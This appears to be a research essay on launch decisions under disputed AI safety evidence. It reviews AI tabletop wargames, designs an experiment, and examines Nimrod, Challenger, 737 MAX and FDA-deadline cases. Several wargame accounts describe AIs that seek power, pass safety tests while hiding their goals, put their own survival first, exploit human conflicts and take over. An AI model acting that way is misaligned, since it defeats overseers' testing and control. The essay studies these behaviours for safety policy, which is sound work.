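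This result is encouraging for anyone who has to act on disputed evidence, because the players could agree on a first step without agreeing on what had happened. The invented chief executive could do something similar by blocking network-attack requests at launch, which would reduce the danger whether her safety team or the outside tester is right about the stray password.

All four groups wanted to switch off infected machines and isolate critical infrastructure from attack, but they doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to coordinate with all the companies that built and ran them. Many of the robots might be imported, so foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate too. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, in case the agents had taken over the software. In two runs, players worried about what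 putting switches in so many products would mean for security and civil rights.

The players were much less united about slowing AI development. Although rogue AI had killed 26 people in the scenario and was spreading around the world, at least some players in every run argued that the United States needed more AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks. They wanted a plan for continuing research and development during the crisis. They also proposed counterattacks, ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

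By the second turn, players in every run said the United States would need China's cooperation, and that it would be useful to have a back channel about rogue AI before such a crisis. The incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 could serve that purpose.

The scenario gives investigators a week to find the cause. The real break-in at Hugging Face took about as long to explain, and the explanation came from OpenAI, whose agents were responsible. RAND's players also expected to depend on companies, noting that AI expertise is concentrated in the private sector and that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks.

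### When the state has backed the developer

The dependence on a developer was much greater in the exercises that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the Cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer.

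The officials first had to decide whether they were facing a national crisis or a routine operational problem. Nobody had set a threshold in advance, so they spent time debating the question instead of responding. They also lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, which made it hard to decide what to protect first.

The real American officials who recalled Fable 5 in June 2026 also had no agreed threshold, but they acted too quickly, about a day after hearing of a single jailbreak. Setting a threshold in advance might have sped up the European players and slowed down the officials.

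The European players also had no reliable way to test FlowGPT themselves, so they depended on whatever risk assessment its developer chose to give them, although they knew it might be biased. Their estimate of p in the break-even formula therefore came from the developer, which had the most to lose if that estimate was high.

Acting against the developer would also have been hard for the government, which would have had to admit that it had failed to oversee a company it had promoted and accept the political and economic consequences of turning against a strategic asset. The two problems probably make each other worse, because a government that doesn't want to act has a reason to believe a reassuring account. Proposals for protecting vulnerable systems included restricting access to the model and less confrontational measures, such as simulating attacks on those systems.

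The officials wanted their governments to have the technical capacity to evaluate AI risks independently. They also saw that governments could use public funding and procurement contracts to get more information from developers. A government that funds a national champion could demand access to its safety evidence before a crisis, when the request wouldn't yet look like an accusation.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the Two Moonshots exercise. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold which it believes represents AGI, and asks for direct government support.

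The players again had to judge technical claims that they couldn't easily check, this time about both China's timetable and the American company's achievement. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly, but they also often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. A company's claim of a sudden jump in ability is a reason for outsiders to test its model before anyone uses it more widely, but many players, who heard the claim alongside news of a Chinese programme, treated it as a reason to invest.

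### If a rival would carry on

The players in Two Moonshots disagreed most over what to do about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's, while those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

The players disagreed partly because they had different views on whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would wanted aggressive action, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. In the formula, this belief weakens the case for waiting because it raises C, the harm from a delay, and leaves less time for testing, which lowers d, the chance of finding a fault. If C rises from 10 to 40 and d falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the break-even risk goes from 2.4%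 to about 17%. Two players who both saw a 10% chance of a serious fault could therefore vote in opposite ways.

In the second turn of the European exercises, a competitor released an open-weight model that was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safety constraints. In the first turn, the government could at least put pressure on a company it had funded. Now restricting FlowGPT would do little to stop the criminals, who could switch to the open-weight model and run it privately.

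The officials needed help from other countries because both the attacks and the model crossed borders, but international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. They also had to decide whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a small group of trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. A small group protects secrets better, but it leaves out countries whose cooperation might be necessary to stop the model from spreading.

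*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dispute about biological weapons, drawn from ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people trying to misuse them.

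They also disagreed about whether AI had transformed the biological threat or had only made existing attackers more effective, and the answer affects how useful a restriction would be. The capability they ranked highest was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help whichever side was right. Like the players in Robot Insurgency, they found it easier to agree on defences than on restrictions.

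### A pause with American support, and one without it

The AI Futures Project's exercises include players for governments, AI companies and the AI itself, so they can show what happens after a government asks for a pause. In two sessions, the organizers made one government unusually cautious and competent.

In the first game, called "Plan A", the American government was the cautious one. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was cautious and wanted to avoid both human extinction and American dominance through AI. The other human players acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts to act. China couldn't get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

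The United States had more computing power and more influence over other countries. If it failed to get a deal, it could continue the race and probably win, with some risk of losing control of its AI. In Plan A, China therefore had good reason to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the benefits. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In "Optimal China", China was the one asking for a pause, and it had little to offer.

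An invented example shows why the American view of the risk matters so much. Suppose the United States values winning outright at 100 and losing control of the AI at zero, and it puts the chance of losing control at 30%. Racing is worth 70 to it. A pause that removed the danger would leave 100 for the two countries to share, so the United States should accept any deal worth more than 70. China, which expects nothing if the race continues, should accept any deal worth more than zero. That leaves 30 to bargain over. If the United States thinks there is no danger, racing is worth 100 to it, and China can't offer it anything better.

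The two sessions are weak evidence about whether governments would choose to pause, because the organizers decided in advance which government wanted to. They do suggest that whether a pause happens depends heavily on which government wants one. Among companies, the leader is more likely than a laggard to agree to a delay, and the same may be true of countries. Timing could also have contributed, since the second session started only about nine months before superintelligence. One of the organizers thinks China could have done better by pushing harder for a deal early.

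The safety tests in the second session missed that the AI wanted power, though it also had some ethical limits. American companies mostly tested it for flagrant misbehaviour, which it would have avoided anyway. This failure would concern the invented chief executive, because more tests of the same kind would have reassured the companies without revealing the problem.

For part of that session, the leading model was available only inside the company that built it. It ran on nearly half of the world's computing power. Holding back a release can prevent misuse by customers, but in this game it also left one AI far ahead of the others.

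Waiting to decide was also risky, because the AIs became very persuasive before they were superhuman in other ways. Eventually, anyone who mattered strategically needed AI advisers, and the AIs exploited conflicts between humans. A leader who put off deciding whether to pause could end up relying on advice from the system she was worried about. Even after non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power, the AIs won.

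### Nobody at the table has the tester's evidence

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, played the AI in another of the project's exercises and wrote about it in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in June 2025. About a dozen people took part. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at training its own successors. The exercise followed the fast timetable in *AI 2027*, in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027.

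Adler, who played the AI, rolled dice at the start to determine its values. The AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity if it had to choose. Other participants played the US president and his chief of staff, and one represented the entire AI safety community.

That person's role is probably the closest in these exercises to the outside tester's in the invented case. Both can warn the decision-makers but have to persuade them to act. An important difference is that the tester has a particular test result and can suggest an audit that might settle what it means.

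By the organizers' accounts, no player in these exercises has to approve or reject a safety case, or respond to an outside evaluator who asks to postpone one launch. Intelligence Rising comes closest, but the facilitator offers the delay, not a critic. Teams might respond differently to a critic with a disputed test result, especially one who asked for only a few days. We can't tell from the 43 games how many of the teams that turned down a delay would have waited a few days for an audit.

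## How much can such an exercise show, and how should one be built?

Most organizers of existing exercises didn't set out to measure how people decide about a delay. Intelligence Rising, for example, is primarily a teaching game (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*). Tecott (2022) warns in *Article Review 157* that designers who want players to leave with a healthier fear of some danger may build a very different game from researchers who want to know what people would do.

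### Four types of exercise

Ellie Bartels, who designs national-security games, distinguished four types of game that can inform policy. The table uses the summary of them by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, and its last column shows how each type applies to the launch decision.

| Type | Purpose | Example about delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System exploration | Bring out experts' beliefs about how a problem works and may develop | Experts talk through what rivals would do if a company postponed a launch |
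| Alternative conditions | Compare decisions under different conditions | Some groups have an hour to decide and others have a day |
| Innovation | Find options that break with current practice | Players look for ways to reduce the danger without postponing the launch |
| Evaluation | Judge players' actions against a standard | Players rule on a safety case that the organizers know to be flawed |

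Only an exercise that compares conditions can show what changes people's decisions. An evaluation game can show how often players get the decision wrong, if there is a right answer. System exploration shows what experts believe a chief executive would do, and they may be mistaken. In an innovation game, a single good idea is useful even if the group that had it was very unusual.

Comparing conditions can also cancel out differences between the players and real executives. Suppose the players are more cautious and approve launches 20 percentage points less often, whatever the deadline. Their approval rates will be too low, but the difference between the hurried and unhurried groups will still be about right.

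Researchers disagree about how well games can predict behaviour. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, recommend games for studying rare events, but think they are better at explaining outcomes than at predicting them. Tecott replies that identifying a cause of people's behaviour makes that behaviour somewhat easier to predict. She agrees that a single game predicts very little, but thinks that a well-designed experiment, run many times, should change our estimate of the effect of a given pressure. That seems right, although the estimate applies most directly to people like the players.

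### What could bias the answer

Lin-Greenberg and his co-authors argue that games resemble real decisions more closely than surveys do, because players talk to each other and face the consequences of their choices. The resemblance may still not be close enough to rely on.

To begin with, the author of the scenario decides whether the danger is real. Lawfare counts control over the players' experience among the strengths of the method, but players can also guess what the author has in mind. Few people would organize an AI safety exercise around a harmless model, so a player who hears that the risk is 5% may privately assume it is much higher and vote to wait. A scenario can also push players the other way. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress faster than they themselves expected, to persuade players that it might be fast, and a faster race makes waiting look more expensive.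 (The timetable later turned out to be surprisingly accurate.)

The facilitator can teach players within a few turns to wait, if every cautious team does well, or to hurry, if a rival always overtakes the team that waits. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising rule on most of what players try, and they varied somewhat in how they decided whether a team's finished AI was safe. Tecott writes that adjudicators sometimes steer a game where they want it to go without acknowledging "their thumb on the scale". The outcomes of these games are therefore weak evidence about the real world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pausing before AGI often prevented a catastrophe, but whether a catastrophe occurred depended on the rules, the dice and the facilitator.

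No team in Intelligence Rising delayed deployment. The players' worries about AI can't explain that result and, if anything, make it more striking, because people who already worry about AI will probably favour delay. Groups were recruited by word of mouth, and five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. A better explanation is that the players were acting. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless may play a reckless chief executive, and the result then reflects that player's opinion of chief executives. The facilitators doubt that confident players are necessarily accurate, and they noticed that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

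Players have nothing real at stake, which could bias their decisions in either direction. Waiting is too easy for them because they don't risk losing customers and staff, as a real chief executive might. But launching a dangerous model also hurts nobody in the exercise, and a bold launch may make it more exciting. Tecott considers it a leap to assume that players would think and behave like policymakers under extreme stress with millions of lives at stake.

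Agreement across a few runs is weaker evidence than it looks. If four groups out of four vote to wait, the true share of similar groups that would do so could still be as low as 47%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a fairly large experiment can be inconclusive. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 107 national-security experts, in 21 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Each team was told, by random assignment, that a new AI weapon was more or less accurate and that its crew was better or worse trained. The weapon's accuracy seemed to affect the teams' decisions, but with only 21 teams the researchers could not rule out chance.

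Finally, most reports come from the organizers. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising designed the game and wrote the account of it with one colleague. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the others. An organizer who fears a race may best remember the games that had one. This probably didn't distort the count of delayed deployments, because a team that accepted the offer would have been memorable. Statements about what "often" happened are less reliable. Outsiders can rarely check them, since game data are hard to get and organizers treat their designs as intellectual property, according to lecture slides published by ISODARCO (2024), an Italian school on disarmament. The slides also mention bias from sponsors. A developer that paid for an exercise about its own launch might prefer a scenario in which launching turns out well.

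### Finding gaps without predicting anything

Many designers would answer that they never meant their games to predict decisions. RAND's Schwabe (1994) wrote in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* that gaming "is not a solution method" and that a good game produces understanding.

This is a strong defence when an exercise exposes a missing power or a missing piece of information. If a player who wants to stop a launch asks which law allows it and nobody can name one, a lawyer can check afterwards whether such a law exists. The gap is real even if the scenario was far-fetched, the players were unusual and the exercise ran only once. The European officials who found that they couldn't test a model themselves learned something true about their governments, however those officials would act in a real crisis.

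But an exercise can reveal gaps without leading anyone to close them. Dougherty recalls in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* that officials took part in several high-profile pandemic exercises in the years before COVID-19. The games often anticipated the course of the pandemic and the policy hurdles the government later faced, but they did not lead the government to prepare. An exercise about delaying a launch should therefore end with a list of gaps and a named person responsible for closing each one.

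### Why language models can't replace the players

Language models could play thousands of games for less than the cost of one conference. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three frontier models play leaders in simulated nuclear crises, and the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call it a category error to treat such games as evidence about human decisions. They say the results are evidence about language models, and that Payne recognizes this limit. They suspect the models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept defeat. A model playing a chief executive would likewise draw on what people have published about AI launches, which may differ a lot from what executives say in private.

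Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate teams in the same US-China crisis. The GPT-3.5 teams chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, while the GPT-4 teams did so for only 8. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when instructed to argue, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. An exercise about disputed evidence needs disagreement, because it has to show what happens when an evaluator objects and a chief executive wants to go ahead.

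These models are now old, and newer ones may imitate people much better. But to find out whether they do so in a launch decision, researchers would first have to run the exercise with people. Simulated players are useful if the question is about the models themselves, for instance if a company plans to have one review its safety cases. Models can also help the organizers. Panda and Reddie suggest using them to draft scenarios, check the drafts for inconsistencies, anticipate players' questions and sort the notes afterwards.

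### An exercise for the launch decision

An exercise on the launch decision could combine two of Bartels's types. It would compare conditions to see whether pressure changes the decision and evaluate the decision against a known right answer.

Each group has four players. The chief executive decides alone after hearing the others. The safety lead presents the safety case. The external evaluator has the full test records and can recommend a delay. The minister can ask the company to wait but can't compel it, as in Britain today.

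The safety case resembles the one for the invented model, but without the stray password. Its claim is that the model can't take over a well-run company network, because it failed in all 40 test runs. The planted flaw is that the developer trained the model further after those runs, and the version it is about to release would succeed in most runs. The old version number is in the test records and the new one is in the launch plan, so anyone who compares them can see that the evidence is about a different model and that the right decision is to wait. In the sound case, the version numbers match, everything else is the same, and the right decision is to launch.

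A lottery assigns each group to one of four conditions:

| | 90 minutes to decide | 30 minutes to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet news | 20 groups | 20 groups |
| Public row | 20 groups | 20 groups |

The organisers should run trials to confirm that a careful group can find the flaw in 30 minutes, because otherwise the short deadline makes the task impossible. Every group also gets a folder of press cuttings. In the "public row" condition, the cuttings show protesters demanding a halt while investors and customers demand the launch. In the quiet condition, the cuttings are equally long but cover a dull subject. Neither folder may contain evidence about the model's safety, because a group that changed its decision could then be responding sensibly to new information.

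The organizers record the decision, the time taken, whether anyone found the flaw and whether that person told the chief executive. They also need to write a rule beforehand for scoring a launch with restrictions, for example that it counts as a wrongful approval unless the restrictions block network attacks. Each player writes down their reasons privately before the group discusses them, so that nobody can adopt someone else's better explanation.

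These records show two kinds of wrongful approval. More time might prevent the kind where nobody notices the version numbers, but it would do little when the evaluator points them out and the chief executive launches anyway.

Without the runs that have a sound safety case, a chief executive could get every decision right by always refusing, without reading anything. Those runs also help show how time pressure affects decisions. Suppose unhurried groups approve 30% of flawed cases and 65% of sound ones. If hurried groups approve 60% of flawed cases and 95% of sound ones, the deadline has made them more willing to approve, but they distinguish sound cases from flawed ones about as well as before. If they approve 60% and 65%, they have almost stopped distinguishing them.

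Several other precautions guard against the biases described above. The exercise ends when the chief executive decides, so the facilitator never has to rule on what happens next. The facilitator works from a script and doesn't know which version of the safety case a group has. Players don't know how many of the safety cases are flawed, and they earn a bonus for a correct decision, which gives them a small stake. The organizers publish their plan before the first run and every group's results after the last one. They should also prepare several flaws that are about equally hard to find, because players may talk to later groups and any single flaw might be unusually easy to miss.

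The exercise would show less about disputes like the one over the stray password. The organizers could give some groups such a case, but they couldn't score the decision as right or wrong.

### How many groups would it take?

Suppose unhurried groups wrongly approve 30% of flawed cases and the organizers want to be able to detect a rise to 60% among hurried ones. The usual formula for the number of groups needed under each deadline is

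n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.3)² = 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.09 ≈ 39.2

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the deadline has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise this large if it is real. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference. Rounded up, the formula gives 40 groups under each deadline, or 80 in all. About 12 wrongful approvals would be expected among the unhurried groups and 24 among the hurried ones. More cautious versions of the formula give between 42 and 49 groups under each deadline.

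The formula counts groups, not people, because four people in one room produce a single decision. With 21 groups, as in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the organizers would miss a rise from 30% to 60% about seven times in ten. To detect a smaller rise, from 30% to 45%, they would need about 160 groups under each deadline.

The same 80 groups can also test the effect of controversy, because 40 of them have a quiet folder and 40 have a noisy one. But 80 groups are too few to show reliably what the two pressures do together. Comparing groups under both pressures with groups under neither takes 40 of each, or 160 groups in total if all four conditions are the same size. Detecting whether the deadline raises wrongful approvals by 30 points more with a noisy folder than with a quiet one would take about 320 groups.

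Eighty groups need 320 players, and a separate set of 80 groups for the sound safety case would double that. The organizers could avoid recruiting the extra players by having every group judge one flawed and one sound case, in random order and with no result announced in between. A group that finds a flaw in the first case will probably search the second one harder, so the organizers should check whether the order affected the judgments.

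The organizers are unlikely to find 80 people who have run an AI company. They could instead recruit managers who have approved risky products in other industries and officials who have handled emergencies, and spread each group evenly across the conditions. If these players approve flawed cases more often under a 30-minute deadline, even with only a small bonus at stake, that would be a reason to worry about real launches, where the pressure is much greater. A deadline that makes no difference to them could still affect a chief executive whose company is at risk.

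## Why do faulty safety cases get approved when a launch is urgent?

Reviewers in aviation, spaceflight and medicine have approved flawed safety arguments when the stakes were high, and official inquiries have reconstructed several of those decisions in detail. Inquiries usually follow accidents, so these cases can show how a bad approval happens but not how often pressure causes one. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes missed warnings look clearer than they did at the time.

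### A safety case for an aircraft that everyone thought was safe

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, blamed the Ministry of Defence, the manufacturer BAE Systems, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the aircraft's safety case, in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

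BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case and a ministry team carried out the third. According to the review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the hot pipe was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry team failed to read the reports carefully and later rated the fire risk from the pipe as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

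Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft had no part in the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. He calls such safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people who write them argue that an aircraft is safe when they should ask what might make it unsafe.

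A safety case built only from reassuring facts is almost worthless as evidence, because its authors could write much the same one for a dangerous aircraft as for a sound one. In the invented example, a test that a faulty model would pass as often as a sound one left the risk at 5%, and a safety case like this would also leave it there.

BAE replied to the review that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Some doubt about the source of the fuel is fair, because most of the wreckage disappeared. But the unfinished hazard analysis was a serious fault wherever the fuel came from.

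Urgency explains only part of this failure. Overworked reviewers can evidently approve a document as carelessly as hurried ones. The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The aircraft were already flying, so nobody was waiting to launch anything. BAE did rush its share of the work, but the ministry was also short of money and staff. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes a target of cutting the military logistics organization's costs by 20% in about five years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the Nimrod team had a heavy workload while the demand for flights was growing.

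### When the engineers had to prove the danger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA was preparing to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning, with freezing weather forecast. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the rockets' joints, and let hot gas escape. In a telephone conference that evening, the company advised NASA in writing not to launch with the seals below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's rocket specialists criticized the data. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that the shuttle exploded 73 seconds after lift-off with seven people aboard.

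Contractors normally had to satisfy NASA that their equipment was ready to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, testified that before the Challenger launch the engineers had to prove that it wasn't. They couldn't prove it with the data they had. The coldest earlier flight had the worst seal damage, but a warm-weather flight had some too, and NASA officials later explained that the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times article *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The engineers had persuaded their vice-president, Bob Lund, to advise against flying. The Online Ethics Center says he reversed himself during the conference under pressure from NASA and his own management, after one of his superiors told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

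When the evidence is weak, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Doubtful data would stop a launch if Thiokol had to show that the seals would hold, but not if the engineers had to show that the seals would fail. NASA's managers could therefore turn a refusal into an approval by shifting the burden of proof, without any new evidence that the shuttle was safe.

The data were also stronger than they looked that evening. The engineers had compared flights on which the seals were damaged and left out the flights without damage. The inquiry later counted both:

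| Temperature of the seals | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. The engineers could probably have drawn up this table with another day to prepare. Using data from the earlier flights, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) estimated that the chance of a catastrophic leak was about 13% at 31°F, the temperature at which Challenger flew, and about 2% at 60°F. On those figures, NASA should have waited for a warmer day unless waiting would have done more than about a tenth as much harm as losing the shuttle and its crew.

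The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded in 1986 that the officials who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's written advice or its engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. William Lucas, who headed NASA's propulsion centre, had heard about the concerns but testified that the "reporting chain" did not require him to pass them on.

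NASA had good reasons to dislike another postponement, because its target of 24 flights a year put pressure on the whole agency. But the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers did not knowingly risk lives to keep to a schedule. For years, they and the engineers had examined damaged seals from successful flights, and each time they had accepted a little more damage as normal. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance", and Haddon-Cave uses the same phrase to describe how the air force got used to the Nimrod's fuel leaks. Thiokol was also asking for a temperature limit it had never requested before, with charts that fell short of NASA's usual standards.

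If Vaughan is right, NASA might have rejected the warning on a less urgent night too. The schedule still mattered, because it left the engineers no time to make a better argument.

### A schedule set by a competitor

In July 2011, American Airlines agreed to buy hundreds of jets from Airbus, including many with new, more efficient engines. Within weeks, Boeing committed to fitting new engines to its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the resulting 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

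A congressional inquiry blamed both Boeing and the FAA for the 737 MAX accidents. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, has a section on pressure from competitors. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists five main factors from the inquiry, starting with production pressures. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports the investigators' conclusion that "schedule pressure was visible to all Boeing employees" on the project.

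Boeing made commercial promises about the 737 MAX long before it could know what its safety work would find. It told customers that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training to fly the MAX, and agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did. Any sign that pilots needed to learn about MCAS, a flight-control program, therefore threatened sales. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the program activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. The company did not give the FAA the test result, and it kept from the pilots who would fly the aircraft the fact that MCAS existed.

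The FAA was in a poor position to find out because it let Boeing employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. The arrangement made some sense, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best and the FAA couldn't have hired enough people to replace them. But these employees depended on Boeing for their careers, and in a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's own summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), calls the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". Levin's *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (2020) describes deception by the company as well as errors by the government, so even a more independent regulator would have needed the simulator result.

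The 737 MAX is better evidence about early commitments than about last-minute haste, because the FAA certified the plane more than five years after Boeing decided to build it. Once a company has promised a date or a feature, acting on a later safety finding can mean breaking that promise. The hypothetical chief executive created a milder version of this problem when she announced that the launch would be on Tuesday.

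### What deadlines do to drug approvals

A single accident can't show how much a deadline contributed, because nobody can observe the same decision without the deadline. Drug approvals provide a better comparison. Since 1992, drug makers have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency has promised to decide most applications by a set date. By 2008, it was promising to decide 90% of new applications within ten months, and the fees covered about half the cost of its drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

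*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared later safety problems in drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those in drugs it approved at other times. The Harvard Gazette (2008) reports that many approvals came just before the deadline. The drugs approved then were more likely to leave the market for safety reasons and more likely to receive a "black box" warning, the most serious warning the FDA can put on a label.

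The FDA said the data contained errors and disputed the conclusion. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the agency's own records were also missing "a whole bunch". He published his raw data, a 151-page memo and a corrected result. Originally, 14% of the near-deadline drugs had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. The corrected figures, for 1993 to 2005, were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others.

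The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs with problems in the near-deadline group and 11 in the other. The gap is ten percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 18 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the gap rests on so few drugs that it would no longer be statistically significant if four of the 13 problems in the near-deadline group turned out to be mistakes. This weakness is less serious because the work has been repeated.

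Another team did find a similar pattern in later data. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA had approved between 2001 and 2010. Products approved close to a deadline had about 1.9 times as many later safety events as the others (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1). However, products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, so a short review doesn't seem to be dangerous in itself.

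The main alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and so end up close to the deadline. The good record of the quickest reviews fits this, since those were probably the easy drugs. The two explanations are hard to separate because the deadlines weren't assigned at random. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why many approvals came in the final weeks, since the FDA could also have met its deadlines by refusing the doubtful drugs or asking for more data. In a 2012 follow-up, Carpenter and other colleagues also found signs that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion. Deadlines probably make some approvals worse, but by less than the threefold difference in the corrected figures suggests.

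### Regulators who made companies wait

In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in West Germany and Britain. The agency gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the month before. Under the law at the time, the company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was thin and declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She did this repeatedly for more than a year, while the company's representatives telephoned, visited and complained to her superiors.

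Early in 1961, Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal linking thalidomide to nerve damage, and she asked Richardson-Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy. That November, a German doctor linked the drug to severe birth defects. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company had given the drug to doctors for trials.

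Kelsey first objected to thalidomide because the company hadn't shown it to be safe, not because she had predicted the birth defects. The law allowed her to insist on that proof. Thiokol's engineers had lost that advantage by the end of their telephone conference, when they were expected to prove that launching was unsafe. Kelsey's superiors also supported her, and waiting did little harm to patients because other sedatives were available. As Gans would expect, the decisive evidence came from use, but in countries that had already allowed the drug to be sold.

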